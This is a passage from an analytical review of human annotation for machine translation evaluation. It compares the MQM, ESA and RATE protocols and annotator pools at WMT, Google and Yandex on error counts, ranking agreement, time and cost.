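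The repeat pool may have overlooked major and minor errors at the same rate. Alternatively, annotators may grade each error relative to the others they mark, so that about a third are labelled major whatever threshold the pool uses. The overlaps between the two MQM runs somewhat support the second explanation. Kocmi and colleagues found an overlapping mark in 50.2% of cases and an overlapping mark with the same severity in only 23.7%, so the severities matched in about 47% of overlaps. If two pools each labelled a random third of their errors major, their severities would match about 56% of the time. Severity labels may also be very noisy, since annotators who repeated their own work matched their earlier severities in only about 58% of overlaps.

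The second ESA pool marked more than twice as many errors as the first but gave higher direct scores, 84.5 against 81.8. Which pool looks stricter therefore depends on whether error counts or scores are compared.

One part of the MQM formula, the weight of major errors relative to minor ones, held up with new annotators. Each ESA annotator marks errors and also gives a score, so Kocmi and colleagues could look for the weights that best predict the score from the marked errors. The best weight for a major error was 4.8 times that for a minor one, close to the 5 in WMT's formula.

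### Why the rankings agree

Kocmi and colleagues used the original MQM run as the standard and counted how many of the 78 pairs of systems each other evaluation put in the same order:

| Evaluation | Pairs in the same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, direct scores | 74 (94.9%) | 0.973 |
| Repeat MQM | 74 (94.9%) | 0.967 |
| ESA, penalties from the marks alone | 70 (89.7%) | 0.934 |
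| WMT's own DA+SQM scores | 69 (88.5%) | 0.890 |

They write that ESA and the repeat MQM "rank systems identically", but only the number of matching pairs is identical. The two rankings must differ because their correlations differ. Both are still very close to the original ranking. With four reversed pairs and correlations this high, no system can have moved by more than two places.

These results are compatible with a sixfold difference in error counts because a pool that misses a similar share of every system's errors still ranks the systems in the same order, as with the imaginary strict and lenient pools. Kocmi and colleagues make a related point about agreement. Citing *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), they say that annotators can have different marking habits without being worse at the task.

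The systems also varied widely in quality. Their penalties in the original campaign ran from 2.96 points for the human translation to 14.23 for the weakest system, so only a very erratic pool would confuse the best with the worst. Some neighbours in the middle of the table were nearly tied. Freitag and colleagues list two commercial systems at 5.64 and 5.67, and three other neighbouring pairs less than 0.4 points apart. A new pool could reverse several such pairs and still detect every large difference in quality.

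Averaging also helps. Kocmi and colleagues found that 60 segments per system from the original MQM data were enough to reproduce 95% of the pairs in that run's final ranking, which they based on 160 segments per system. A match of 94.9% is therefore about what the original annotators achieved with under half of their data.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, measured agreement with the original MQM on the 145 source segments that all the pools had judged. They used soft pairwise accuracy, a version of pairwise accuracy that compares the statistical confidence with which two evaluations rank each pair of systems. An evaluation scores lower when its result for a pair is uncertain and the original MQM's is not. The repeat MQM scored 88.9%. BLEU, an automatic metric from 2002 that counts word sequences shared with a reference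 translation, scored 88.0%, and the difference was not significant. If BLEU can nearly match trained professionals at ranking these systems, agreement on the ranking is weak evidence that a pool annotated well.

The same analysis makes it possible to compare a change of protocol with a change of pool, because Google had collected two further sets of MQM marks on these translations. Proietti and colleagues made sure that no annotator contributed to more than one set:

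| Compared with the original MQM | Order of systems | Order of translations of the same segment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's second MQM set | 93.2% | 57.7% |
| Google's third MQM set | 93.5% | 58.4% |
| First ESA run | 90.4% | 46.7% |
| Second ESA run | 89.1% | 49.7% |
| Repeat MQM | 88.9% | 46.7% |

Although the repeat MQM used the same protocol as Google's sets, it agreed with the original no better than the ESA runs did. Other annotators working for Google agreed with the original more. On this evidence, who organises the annotation matters at least as much as whether the annotators follow MQM or ESA. The gap in agreement is much larger for single segments than for whole systems, as one would expect if averaging hides a lot of disagreement.

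Some of that gap follows from the low counts. At 0.53 marks per segment, at least 47% of the translations in the repeat run had no marks at all, so the repeat pool often gave equal scores to translations that the original pool had scored differently. Proietti and colleagues also warn that 145 segments may be too few for reliable estimates. Still, Kocmi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. On single segments, the repeat MQM had a Kendall correlation of 0.189 with the original, lower than the first ESA run (0.227), the second (0.250) and even DA+SQM (0.209), whose annotators did not mark errors.

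### How much of one set another set covers

If the original annotators simply marked more, their marks should include most of the errors that the other pools found. To test this, Kocmi and colleagues measured the share of one set's marks that overlapped with another set's by at least one character. The original MQM marks covered 93% of the ESA marks, while the ESA marks covered only 29% of the original ones. The original marks also covered 89% of the repeat MQM marks, which covered 32% of the original ones.

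Most of this imbalance comes from the difference in the number of marks. The ESA figures apparently come from the first run, which had 0.45 marks per segment against 3.37 in the original. Even if every ESA mark matched a different original mark, ESA would cover only 0.45 / 3.37 = 13% of the original's marks. The reported figure is more than twice as high, partly because a long ESA mark can overlap several short ones, and partly because Kocmi and colleagues counted a segment as 100% covered when the set to be covered had no marks in it.

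This rule raises coverage when annotators mark few errors, and an annotator who marked nothing would be fully covered by everyone. ESA averaged 0.45 marks per segment, so at least 55% of the segments had no ESA mark and counted as perfect matches. For overall coverage to be 93%, coverage of the remaining segments can have been at most about 84% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.84 ≈ 0.93). It was even lower if some segments had several ESA marks, because more segments would then have had none.

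The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Since 30.8% of the original MQM segments had no marked errors, the rule alone should give ESA at least 30.8% coverage of the original, but the reported figure is 29%. Perhaps Kocmi and colleagues calculated the two percentages on different selections of segments.

Dense marking also makes accidental overlap likely, because two marks matched if they shared a single character. If the original marks averaged two words, they would cover more than a third of an 18-word segment. The 93% figure therefore overstates the real overlap, although the original annotators probably caught most of what the ESA annotators caught, and a great deal more.

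### The same annotators two months later

Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark the same documents again in the same order after two months, under both ESA and MQM. They also measured agreement between pools by comparing the two ESA runs with each other and the repeat MQM with the original. Error recall in the table is the share of segments with an error marked in one annotation that also have one marked in the other.

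| | Kendall correlation | Pearson correlation | Error recall | Error recall, major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, same annotators | 0.149 | 0.403 | 69.6% | 82.6% |
| MQM, same annotators | 0.207 | 0.189 | 61.9% | 82.1% |
| ESA, two pools | 0.254 | 0.482 | 66.6% | 84.8% |
| MQM, two pools | 0.116 | 0.281 | 40.1% | 62.9% |

Kocmi and colleagues incorrectly say in the text that ESA has the higher value on every measure. When annotators repeated their own work, the Kendall correlation was 0.149 with ESA and 0.207 with MQM. The first version of the paper, from June 2024, has 0.109 for MQM, which would make the sentence correct, so they evidently revised the number later without updating the text. On the revised figures, whether annotators are more consistent with ESA depends on the measure. MQM annotators kept the order of their scores more consistently, while ESA scores had the stronger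 linear relationship (Pearson's correlation).

The comparison of agreement between pools, where ESA's advantage looks larger, is unfair to MQM. The two ESA pools used the same software and instructions, and one marked about twice as many errors as the other. The two MQM pools used different software and saw the documents in a different order, and one marked more than six times as many errors as the other. A pool that leaves most segments unmarked is bound to have low recall against a pool that marks most of them. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge the differences in software and order, and their figures can't show whether ESA or MQM would produce more agreement under equal conditions.

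With ESA, annotators from two vendors agreed with each other more than annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments, on both correlations. This is also odd, since one would expect people to match their own judgments at least as well as a stranger's. Kocmi and colleagues don't explain it, but one possible cause is haste in the second round.

In their second round, the MQM annotators were fairly consistent about which translations had problems, but much less consistent about where and what the problems were. They flagged an error again in about 62% of the segments where they had marked one before. Only 29% of the individual marks overlapped between rounds, and only 11.6% also had the same severity and broad category.

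### Planted errors

Planting errors is the best way to check whether an annotator pool overlooks them. The random words that Kocmi and colleagues inserted as attention checks can be used this way. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Each annotator judged both versions.

| | ESA | Repeat MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |
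| Damaged version got more marks | 54% | 70% |
| Damaged version got a worse score | 86% | 78% |

ESA annotators left 44% of these errors unmarked, and MQM annotators left 24%. Anyone who reads the sentence will notice random words, so tolerance of style problems can't fully explain the low counts in these pools. Some annotators either weren't reading closely or didn't bother to mark what they saw. ESA annotators often seem to have seen the problem, because they scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases. Kocmi and colleagues therefore consider the missing marks less of a concern for ESA. That is fair if the aim is to rank systems, but a developer who wants to know where a translation went wrong needs the marks.

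The pools also counted the same planted errors differently. The average number of marks rose by about one per segment in both pools, even though ESA annotators marked far fewer of the planted errors. The ESA annotators who did mark them must often have used several marks for one error. Kocmi and colleagues give no planted-error results for the original MQM annotators, so it isn't known how many a pool with 3.37 marks per segment would catch.

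### What caused the sixfold gap

In the revised version of their paper, Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two MQM runs mainly to "differences in annotation crowds". Their ESA runs offer some support, since the second pool marked 2.2 times as many errors as the first on the same translations, with the same software and instructions. But a difference of that size would explain only part of the gap between the MQM runs, leaving a factor of almost three unexplained.

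The MQM runs also differed in their software, document order and instructions. Kocmi and colleagues told annotators that highlighting the rough area of an error was enough, and described major errors as ones that seriously change the meaning, make the text difficult to read or reduce its usability. Google's annotators followed the 2021 MQM guidelines. Quality control probably differed too. Kocmi and colleagues describe the original run as having high quality assurance but don't say what it involved, and they have no record of how long its annotators spent.

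How a task is set up can also change the error counts. Zouhar and colleagues had 21 professional translators do ESA on the same segments, but with errors already marked by GPT-4, which the translators could keep, change or delete. GPT-4 had marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the translators' final count was 1.63, compared with 0.45 in the first ESA run. The annotators were different from those in the first run, but their count is so close to GPT-4's that its suggestions are the most likely main cause of the increase. The average score also fell, from 81.8 to 76.7.

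Having annotators review their own work has a smaller effect. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Google's annotators reviewed their own marks on the news texts from the same campaign. For English–German, they kept 83% of the marks unchanged and added 41 new ones for every 100 they had made. Google's pool had by far the highest count, yet it had still missed many errors that its own members considered worth marking.

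Differences in personal strictness are unlikely to be the main cause of the sixfold gap between the two pools of ten people. In Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study, the English–German annotators shared the same training, instructions and software, and every one stayed within 20% of the pool's mean penalty. The gap therefore probably comes from something that each pool's members share. "Annotation crowds" is a reasonable explanation if it covers a pool's training, management and habits, but the data don't show that Google's translators were more skilled. Testing that would require giving both pools the same software, instructions and time.

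### Whether ESA needs trained experts

Kocmi and colleagues say in their abstract that ESA matches the quality of MQM "without the requirement of expensive MQM experts". The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Since the MQM annotators also earned twice as much per hour, each MQM segment cost almost three times as much as an ESA segment.

The ranking results support a narrow version of the claim. People without MQM training, using ESA, ranked the systems as well as MQM professionals did, even though the rankings were compared against an MQM run. But the ESA annotators weren't beginners. Kocmi and colleagues call one pool experienced, the other consisted of translators, and both earned a translator's normal wage. All had to mark every practice sentence in a tutorial correctly before starting.

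Training may also matter more for the marks than for the scores. Penalties calculated from ESA marks put 70 pairs of systems in the right order, four fewer than the repeat MQM, and ESA annotators marked fewer of the planted errors. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the marks ranked systems less accurately because the annotators were bilingual speakers and translators instead of MQM professionals. The instructions may have contributed, because ESA annotators were told in one practice item to mark nothing in an awkward translation and just give it a score of about 70.

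The experiment had no MQM professionals using ESA and no bilingual speakers using MQM, so it can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of training. An English–Russian repeat of ESA has since compared different levels of annotator more directly.

WMT adopted ESA, but according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), it used professional translators rather than untrained bilinguals for the ESA annotation in its 2024 campaign. Dropping the error categories may still widen the choice of annotators where MQM specialists are scarce. WMT (2025) assigned ESA to language pairs including English–Maasai and English–Bhojpuri.

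For budget reasons, Kocmi and colleagues studied only English–German, and they think it unlikely that other languages would give very different results. The 2021 comparison of crowd workers and professionals gives some reason for doubt, because the two groups agreed much less on the ranking of Chinese–English systems than on the ranking of English–German systems.

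## The same English–Russian translations judged by three levels of annotator

Yandex, a Russian technology company with its own translation service, has twice compared annotators of different levels on the same English–Russian translations. Both times, WMT's annotators marked far fewer errors than Yandex's in-house annotators, who were bilingual but not required to have a translation background. Professional translators marked more errors than the in-house annotators, but this difference was much smaller. Translation skill therefore can't explain most of the difference between WMT's annotators and the professionals.

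### Error counts in three pools

For the first study, Popov and colleagues took 497 source segments from WMT's 2024 test set, covering news, literature, social media and speech. Each segment had eight Russian translations, one by a human translator and seven by the top-rated machine translation systems, for a total of 3,976 translations.

WMT's annotators had already judged these translations with ESA during the official campaign. Yandex's in-house annotators judged them again with ESA. They were native Russian speakers who had tested at level C1 in English, the second-highest of six levels on the common European scale. The third pool was 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation, whom Yandex calls experts. They had passed an interview and a test in which they corrected translations, analysing the context and checking facts. The experts used RATE, the protocol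 with five severity levels.

| | WMT annotators | In-house annotators | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Penalty per segment (MQM weights) | 1.5 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Average score (0–100) | 86.7 | 70.9 | 78.3 |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |

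The in-house annotators marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators under nominally the same protocol. The experts marked 40% more than the in-house annotators, but almost all of the extra errors were minor or ones the experts graded as arguable (0.33 per segment). The two Yandex pools marked nearly the same number of major errors, so their penalties differ by only 12%.

The match in major errors may be partly a coincidence. RATE has a middle grade, which Popov and colleagues count as minor, and the experts used it 1.25 times per segment. ESA has only two grades, so an ESA annotator might well call some of those errors major.

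Of the 4.66 errors per segment that the experts marked, 3.00 were problems of form, such as grammar, style or unnatural phrasing, and only 1.56 changed the meaning. The errors that the in-house annotators missed may have been these problems of form, but nobody can check because ESA doesn't record error categories.

Annotators also need more than fluency to notice some errors of meaning. In one example from the RATE guidelines, the translation of "Drain the fluid from the FRONT differential" uses a Russian word for any liquid, although the text means gear oil. Someone who knows both languages but not cars would probably accept this. Another example is a literal translation of "We've all been there", which should look wrong to any Russian speaker who knows the idiom.

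The in-house annotators gave the lowest scores even though the experts marked more errors. Comparing scores instead of error marks changes which pool looks stricter, as it did with the two ESA runs on English–German. The scores also measure slightly different things. ESA's scale measures how much of the meaning survives, while the experts' figure is the average of their separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

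It is less clear that WMT's annotators belong at the lowest of the three levels. Popov and colleagues write that their in-house annotators had to meet stronger requirements than WMT's. But *LLMs as Span Annotators* says that WMT used professional translators that year. If that is right and holds for English–Russian, annotators who were not required to have translation experience marked five times as many errors as professionals. In 2025, WMT's English–Russian annotators were bilingual speakers from the paid crowd of Toloka AI, a data-labelling company.

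### How the order of the systems changed

Each pool ranked the translations in two ways, by the annotators' direct scores and by penalties calculated from their marks:

| Rank | WMT, scores | In-house, scores | Experts, scores | WMT, marks | In-house, marks | Experts, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dubformer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
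| Unbabel-Tower70B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Yandex | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| ONLINE-G | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama3-70B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two weakest systems come last in all six rankings, and most of the changes are among the top five. Eight sets of translations make 28 pairs. By scores, the in-house annotators and WMT's annotators each agreed with the experts on the order of 25 pairs, although one pool marked a seventh as many errors as the experts and the other nearly three-quarters as many. By marks, the in-house annotators agreed with the experts on 25 pairs and WMT's annotators on 23.

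Ranking systems by the errors WMT's annotators marked, instead of by the scores they gave, changed the order of six pairs of systems. Replacing WMT's annotators with either of the other pools, while still ranking by scores, changed fewer. With so few marks per segment, a handful of errors can decide a system's position.

Every evaluation places the human translation in the top four, but only two place it first. The experts rank it first by score, apparently because they rate fluency separately under RATE. They gave it 87.08 for fluency, ahead of Dubformer at 84.08. For accuracy, they ranked it third, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5. The in-house annotators' ESA scores put the same three translations in the same order. The experts' different ranking of the human translation therefore seems to come from the RATE questions at least as much as from their skill.

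Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machine translation systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy but not in fluency. They base this on one human translation in one language direction, and retests of Microsoft's parity claim showed that the choice of human translation strongly affects the result.

The pools also differed in how many significance clusters they produced:

| | WMT annotators | In-house annotators | Experts |
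|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by scores | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters by marks | 4 | 5 | 8 |

By WMT's scores, seven of the eight translations were statistically tied, and only Llama3-70B differed from the rest. The small sample is part of the reason, but even WMT's full 2024 data add only one more cluster, by separating out the human translation. The general pattern is plausible, because a pool that marks more errors should be able to separate more systems, as the imaginary strict pool did.

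The exact numbers of clusters are harder to accept. If eight systems form eight clusters, every pair of neighbouring systems in the ranking must differ significantly. The experts gave one such pair, Claude 3.5 and the human translation, average penalties of 9.27 and 9.38. In an ordinary comparison of two averages over 497 segments each, a gap of 0.11 would be significant only if penalties typically differed from the average by less than one point, but they ranged up to about 50.

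Popov and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which compares ranks instead of averages and can find a difference where the averages agree. But they also calculated RATE scores from the same experts' marks, and by that measure the top three translations are not significantly different, although their averages are up to 1.3 points apart. Relying on the experts' eight clusters would be unwise until someone has recalculated them.

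Yandex also has an interest in the outcome, since one of the systems is its own. Dmitry Popov, Ekaterina Enikeeva and Nikolay Karpachev worked on both evaluation studies and on the translation system, which Karpachev, Enikeeva and colleagues describe in *Yandex Submission to the WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*. The experts show no sign of favouring Yandex, which they ranked fifth by both measures. The in-house annotators' marks put it third, just ahead of the human translation (9.93 points against 10.01). This tiny difference reversed when Popov and colleagues had the in-house pool annotate everything twice more and averaged the three sets.

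### Time as an explanation

The experts spent much longer on each segment than the other annotators, so they may have found more errors simply because they read more carefully. Popov and colleagues report that the experts' median time per segment was 11 times that of WMT's annotators, and they attribute the additional errors found to both qualifications and time.

That ratio is doubtful. The 34 seconds for WMT appears to be Kocmi and colleagues' figure for English–German translations from the previous year's campaign. Popov and colleagues quote it with the 49 seconds for MQM from the same experiment, and they break down times by text type only for their own two pools. *Beyond Prompts*, Yandex's second study, gives about 68 seconds per segment for WMT's English–Russian annotation in 2025.

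A fairer comparison uses segments of similar length. The English–German segments averaged 18 words, and Yandex's social media segments averaged 18 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). On the social media segments, the in-house annotators took a median of 1.80 minutes, about three times the 34 seconds for English–German, and the experts took 3.84 minutes, about seven times as long. The gap is smaller than the headline ratio but still very large.

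Much of the difference in error counts could come from how long the annotators spent. Dividing the median time by the average number of errors gives 52 seconds per error for WMT's annotators, 44 for the in-house annotators and 81 for the experts. These figures are rough, especially the first, but they suggest that the in-house annotators found five times as many errors as WMT's by spending four times as long. Some of the experts' extra time went into grading and writing, because RATE involves more of both than ESA.

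However, finding more errors may also lengthen the median time, since an annotator needs longer to mark five errors than one.

More time isn't always necessary either. The AI-marked errors that raised the error counts in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues also cut the time per error span from 71 seconds to 31. Apparently, showing annotators where to look can replace some of the time they spend searching. To separate the effect of time from that of skill, researchers would have to give similar annotators different amounts of time for the same translations, which neither Yandex study did.

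### Experts and in-house annotators with the same training

*Beyond Prompts* is mainly about language models as evaluators, but it contains the cleanest comparison of the human pools. Yandex took 300 source segments from WMT's 2024 and 2025 test sets, with two translations of each. Its 35 experts and 82 in-house annotators were recruited to much the same standards as before. This time, both pools used RATE, received the same training materials and attended a calibration session, where they discussed difficult cases from previously annotated translations.

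Three experts marked every translation. The researchers used two of the three sets of marks as answer keys, scored the third expert against each key and averaged the results. They scored the in-house and WMT annotators the same way. A mark counted as correct if it shared at least one character with a mark in the key, and each mark could match only one other.

The experts saw both translations of a segment together. The in-house annotators worked under two conditions, seeing the translations either together or one at a time. Ranking accuracy in the table is the share of the 300 pairs in which an annotator's marks favoured the same translation as the expert's.

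| Compared with an expert | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall of major errors | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| In-house, both translations together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| In-house, one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 26.6% | 42.7% |

The first two rows compare annotators who had the same protocol, training and display. The in-house annotators found 84% as many of an expert's errors as another expert did, with slightly higher precision, and the gap in F1 is only 2.7 points. They did worse on major errors, where their recall was almost 10 points lower than the experts'. This qualifies the first study's finding that the two pools marked similar numbers of major errors, because annotators can mark similar numbers without finding the same errors.

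Showing in-house annotators one translation at a time lowered their F1 by a further 5.1 points, a larger drop than the one from experts to in-house annotators. Recall fell by 7.5 points in both cases. These results may overstate the effect of the display, because the experts who produced the answer keys also saw two translations together. Two translations side by side draw attention to the places where they differ, so annotators with the same display could match the experts better just by looking at the same places.

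The largest drop by far, 17.1 points of F1, is between the in-house annotators who saw one translation at a time and WMT's annotators. These two pools differed in protocol, training and time, but perhaps not much in translation background.

In the same figures, recall divided by precision gives the number of marks relative to the answer key, about 0.20 for WMT's annotators. The two experts whose marks served as keys averaged 5.48 and 5.22 spans per segment, so WMT's annotators marked about 1.1 per segment. The in-house annotators marked roughly 4.5 when they saw both translations together and 3.7 when they saw one at a time. Even if every mark by WMT's annotators had matched the key, their recall could have been at most about 20% and their F1 about 33.

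WMT's annotators had the highest precision, as one would expect if they marked mostly obvious errors. Their marks were more likely than a second expert's to match the first expert's. But they missed nearly three-quarters of the errors that an expert graded major, so leniency about small style errors can't fully explain their low counts.

The precision figure is also a better guide than the overlap reported in the first study. Popov and colleagues found that the experts' marks covered 90% of the marks made by WMT's annotators, and took this to mean that the experts had found the same errors and many more. As in the English–German study, unmarked segments counted as fully covered, which inflates the figure. On the segments that WMT's annotators marked, coverage was at most about 85%. In *Beyond Prompts*, which uses different segments and stricter matching, only 61.9% of WMT's marks match those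 of a given expert.

### How reliable the experts' standard is

The experts define the standard in this comparison, but they often disagree with each other. One expert found less than half of the errors another had marked and missed about a third of the major ones. Differences over where an error begins and ends explain only a little of this disagreement. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to determine whether two marks described the same error, the experts' F1 rose to only 53.1.

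An in-house annotator loses precision by marking a real error that the expert missed. The comparison therefore measures how closely someone's marks match an expert's, which gives an advantage to another expert, who passed the same selection test. Planted errors, which Kocmi and colleagues used to check attention, would give a standard that doesn't depend on either pool.

*Beyond Prompts* reports that two experts together marked 10.64 spans per segment, which is nearly the sum of their separate counts, 5.48 and 5.22. The combined figure therefore seems to count shared marks twice, so it is not evidence of low overlap between the experts. Given the overlap in the table, merging the shared marks would give a total of around 8.

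WMT's annotators had a ranking accuracy of 42.7%, while random guessing would give about 50%. They probably didn't systematically prefer the worse translation. With about one mark per segment, they must often have given both translations the same penalty, and the researchers probably counted these ties as wrong. If a third of the pairs were tied, WMT's annotators agreed with the expert on 64% of the rest, about as often as in-house annotators who saw one translation at a time. Ties are still failures if the aim is to choose between two translations, but they don't show that annotators preferred the worse one.

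The 7-point gap in ranking accuracy between experts and in-house annotators using the same display is also uncertain. With only 300 pairs, the gap is about two standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. The 3-point gap between the two in-house conditions could easily be chance.

Yandex also chose difficult segments for which the competing translations differed. These segments help test whether annotators notice subtle differences, but they aren't a random sample of what systems produce. The gaps between pools might be smaller on easier text, where there are fewer errors to find.

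### What the extra expertise costs

*Beyond Prompts* estimates the cost of having one annotator judge each of 10,000 translations with RATE:

| | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, both translations together | 3,542 | $48,920 |
| In-house, both translations together | 1,625 | $6,500 |
| In-house, one at a time | 1,717 | $6,865 |

Experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment, while in-house annotators took 5. The totals in the table work out to more, about 21 and 10 minutes per translation, because some segments took far longer than the median. Experts cost about seven and a half times as much because they worked more slowly and earned more per hour. Dividing cost by hours gives $13.81 an hour for experts and $4.00 for in-house annotators, although the paper's ethics statement describes the experts' wage as only about double.

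Someone who mainly wants to rank systems may get more for their money from several in-house annotations per translation than from one by an expert. In a small test in the first study, using three in-house annotations per segment instead of one brought the ranking by scores into agreement with the experts' on 26 of 28 pairs, up from 25. In the ranking by marks, the human translation moved from fourth place to third, where the experts had put it. The scores became more stable, but the number of clusters stayed the same. At the later study's rates, three in-house annotations would cost less than half as much as one by an expert.

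Repeated annotation is less certain to help a developer who wants a list of errors. Combining the marks of several in-house annotators would catch more of the errors that experts find, but it would also add more marks that experts reject. Adding more in-house annotators won't help catch a mistranslation of "gear oil" if none of them knows the right word.

Showing annotators two translations together seems worthwhile at either level of expertise. For the in-house annotators, it cost 5% less than showing one at a time and brought their marks closer to the experts'.

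### Choosing annotators or choosing a protocol

Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the protocol. Their main evidence is the fivefold gap between WMT's annotators and the in-house pool, which both used the ESA protocol.

The first study shows that the protocol alone is a poor guide to how many errors annotators will mark. The in-house annotators marked 3.34 errors per segment with ESA, much closer to what the experts marked with RATE than to what other annotators marked with ESA. The two MQM runs on English–German differed by even more.

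The two ESA protocols differed, although Popov and colleagues call them identical. Yandex added examples of major and minor errors specific to English–Russian translation and showed eight translations of each segment at once. Its software also let annotators highlight omitted content in the source text and had a special mark for missing punctuation. The in-house annotators had passed an English test and took longer. Any of these differences could raise the number of marks, and only the English test concerns how Yandex selected people.

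The second study suggests that selection accounts for a modest part of the gap. Recall differed by 7.5 points between experts and in-house annotators with the same training and display, and by 34.5 points between experts and WMT's annotators. Even the 7.5-point difference can't be attributed to translation skill alone, because the experts were also paid more and their median time was nearly three times as long. The study doesn't show how much Yandex gained by testing its in-house annotators' English, because it had no untested group with the same training.

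A better experiment would have the same annotators use each protocol. Popov and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was too expensive with highly skilled annotators. The in-house pool could answer much of the question more cheaply by judging the same translations again with WMT's instructions, software and display. At the rates in *Beyond Prompts*, rejudging all 3,976 would cost less than $3,000.

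## Annotators and agreement across languages in large evaluation campaigns

Yandex could compare its pools because they all judged the same translations. In a large campaign such as WMT's, each language pair has its own pool and often its own vendor, so the pools for two languages never judge the same output. Anyone can see from the records how much error counts, working time and agreement vary between languages, but explaining why is much harder because the annotators, systems, translation quality and sometimes text length also change with the language.

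### Who did the marking

In 2022, Google's professional translators produced WMT's MQM marks for English–German and Chinese–English, and the translation company Unbabel supplied the translators for English–Russian. The three pools had seven, four and four people. If the Russian marks had been stricter than the German ones, nobody could have told whether the cause was Unbabel's training, the habits of the four translators or worse translations.

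By 2025, seven organisations were supplying annotators for 16 language pairs, as listed in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*:

| Supplier | Language pairs | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | English–Chinese, English–Japanese | Professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating machine translation |
| Toloka | English into Arabic (Egyptian), Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | Bilingual native speakers who had performed well on the platform |
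| Charles University | English–Czech, Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian | Linguists, annotators, researchers and students |
| Venga Global | English–Korean, Japanese–Chinese | Professional translators |
| Luisa Language Solutions | English–Estonian | Professional translators |
| Árni Magnússon Institute | English–Icelandic | Paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience |
| Cohere | English–Italian | In-house staff who annotate language model output |

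The paper's abstract calls all of these people professional annotators, and its account of ESA calls them professional translators. Its own list shows professional translators for only six of the 16 pairs, and two of those six used MQM. The other ten had capable bilingual speakers who may or may not have been professional translators.

The organisers also dropped the planted errors that earlier campaigns had used to catch inattentive annotators, because they considered them expensive and unreliable. Instead, every ESA annotator for a language completed the same control task, which took about an hour. Each segment was also annotated twice, which gave a second way to measure agreement. A control task can show that one annotator is stricter than the rest, but it is less useful for detecting a pool in which everyone reads carelessly, because careless annotators may still agree with each other.

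The 2026 evaluation was much larger. *In the Blind*, by Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues, reports that it had 383 annotators in 23 campaigns and that the busiest annotator supplied only 3.8% of the annotations. The 14 ESA campaigns of 2025 had about 130 annotators in total. WMT (2026) listed 23 language pairs in its plans for the year, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and thanked 15 partners for sponsoring translations and human evaluation. Some partners are cultural institutes for a single small language, so the range of suppliers has probably widened further.

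Attention checks returned in 2026, but second annotations became rarer. In the data that Kanojia and colleagues analyzed, only 19.2% of segment-system pairs have more than one annotation. Annotating most pairs only once lets WMT cover more languages and systems for its money, but agreement between annotators can be measured only on the remaining pairs.

### Agreement by language in 2025

The 2025 campaign has the most useful records on agreement. This table covers the ESA language pairs with more than one annotator. Agreement is the average Pearson correlation between the scores that pairs of annotators gave in the control task.

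| Language pair | Annotators | Seconds per segment | Errors per segment | Of which major | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic (Egyptian) | 3 | 40 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 97 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 62 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 23 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| English–Serbian | 4 | 89 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 90 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
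| English–Italian | 7 | 101 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 68 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 36 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 89 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 96 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 57 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

The paper lists one annotator each for English–Czech and Czech–German, although Charles University supplied several kinds of annotators. At 81 seconds per segment, a single person would have needed about 195 hours for Czech–German alone. Several annotators may have shared one login, which would make it impossible to tell their work apart.

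The vendor doesn't determine agreement, since Toloka's six pools include both the highest and lowest agreement in the table. Toloka presumably recruited and managed these pools in similar ways, but they differed in the language, the few annotators who speak it and the translations they judged.

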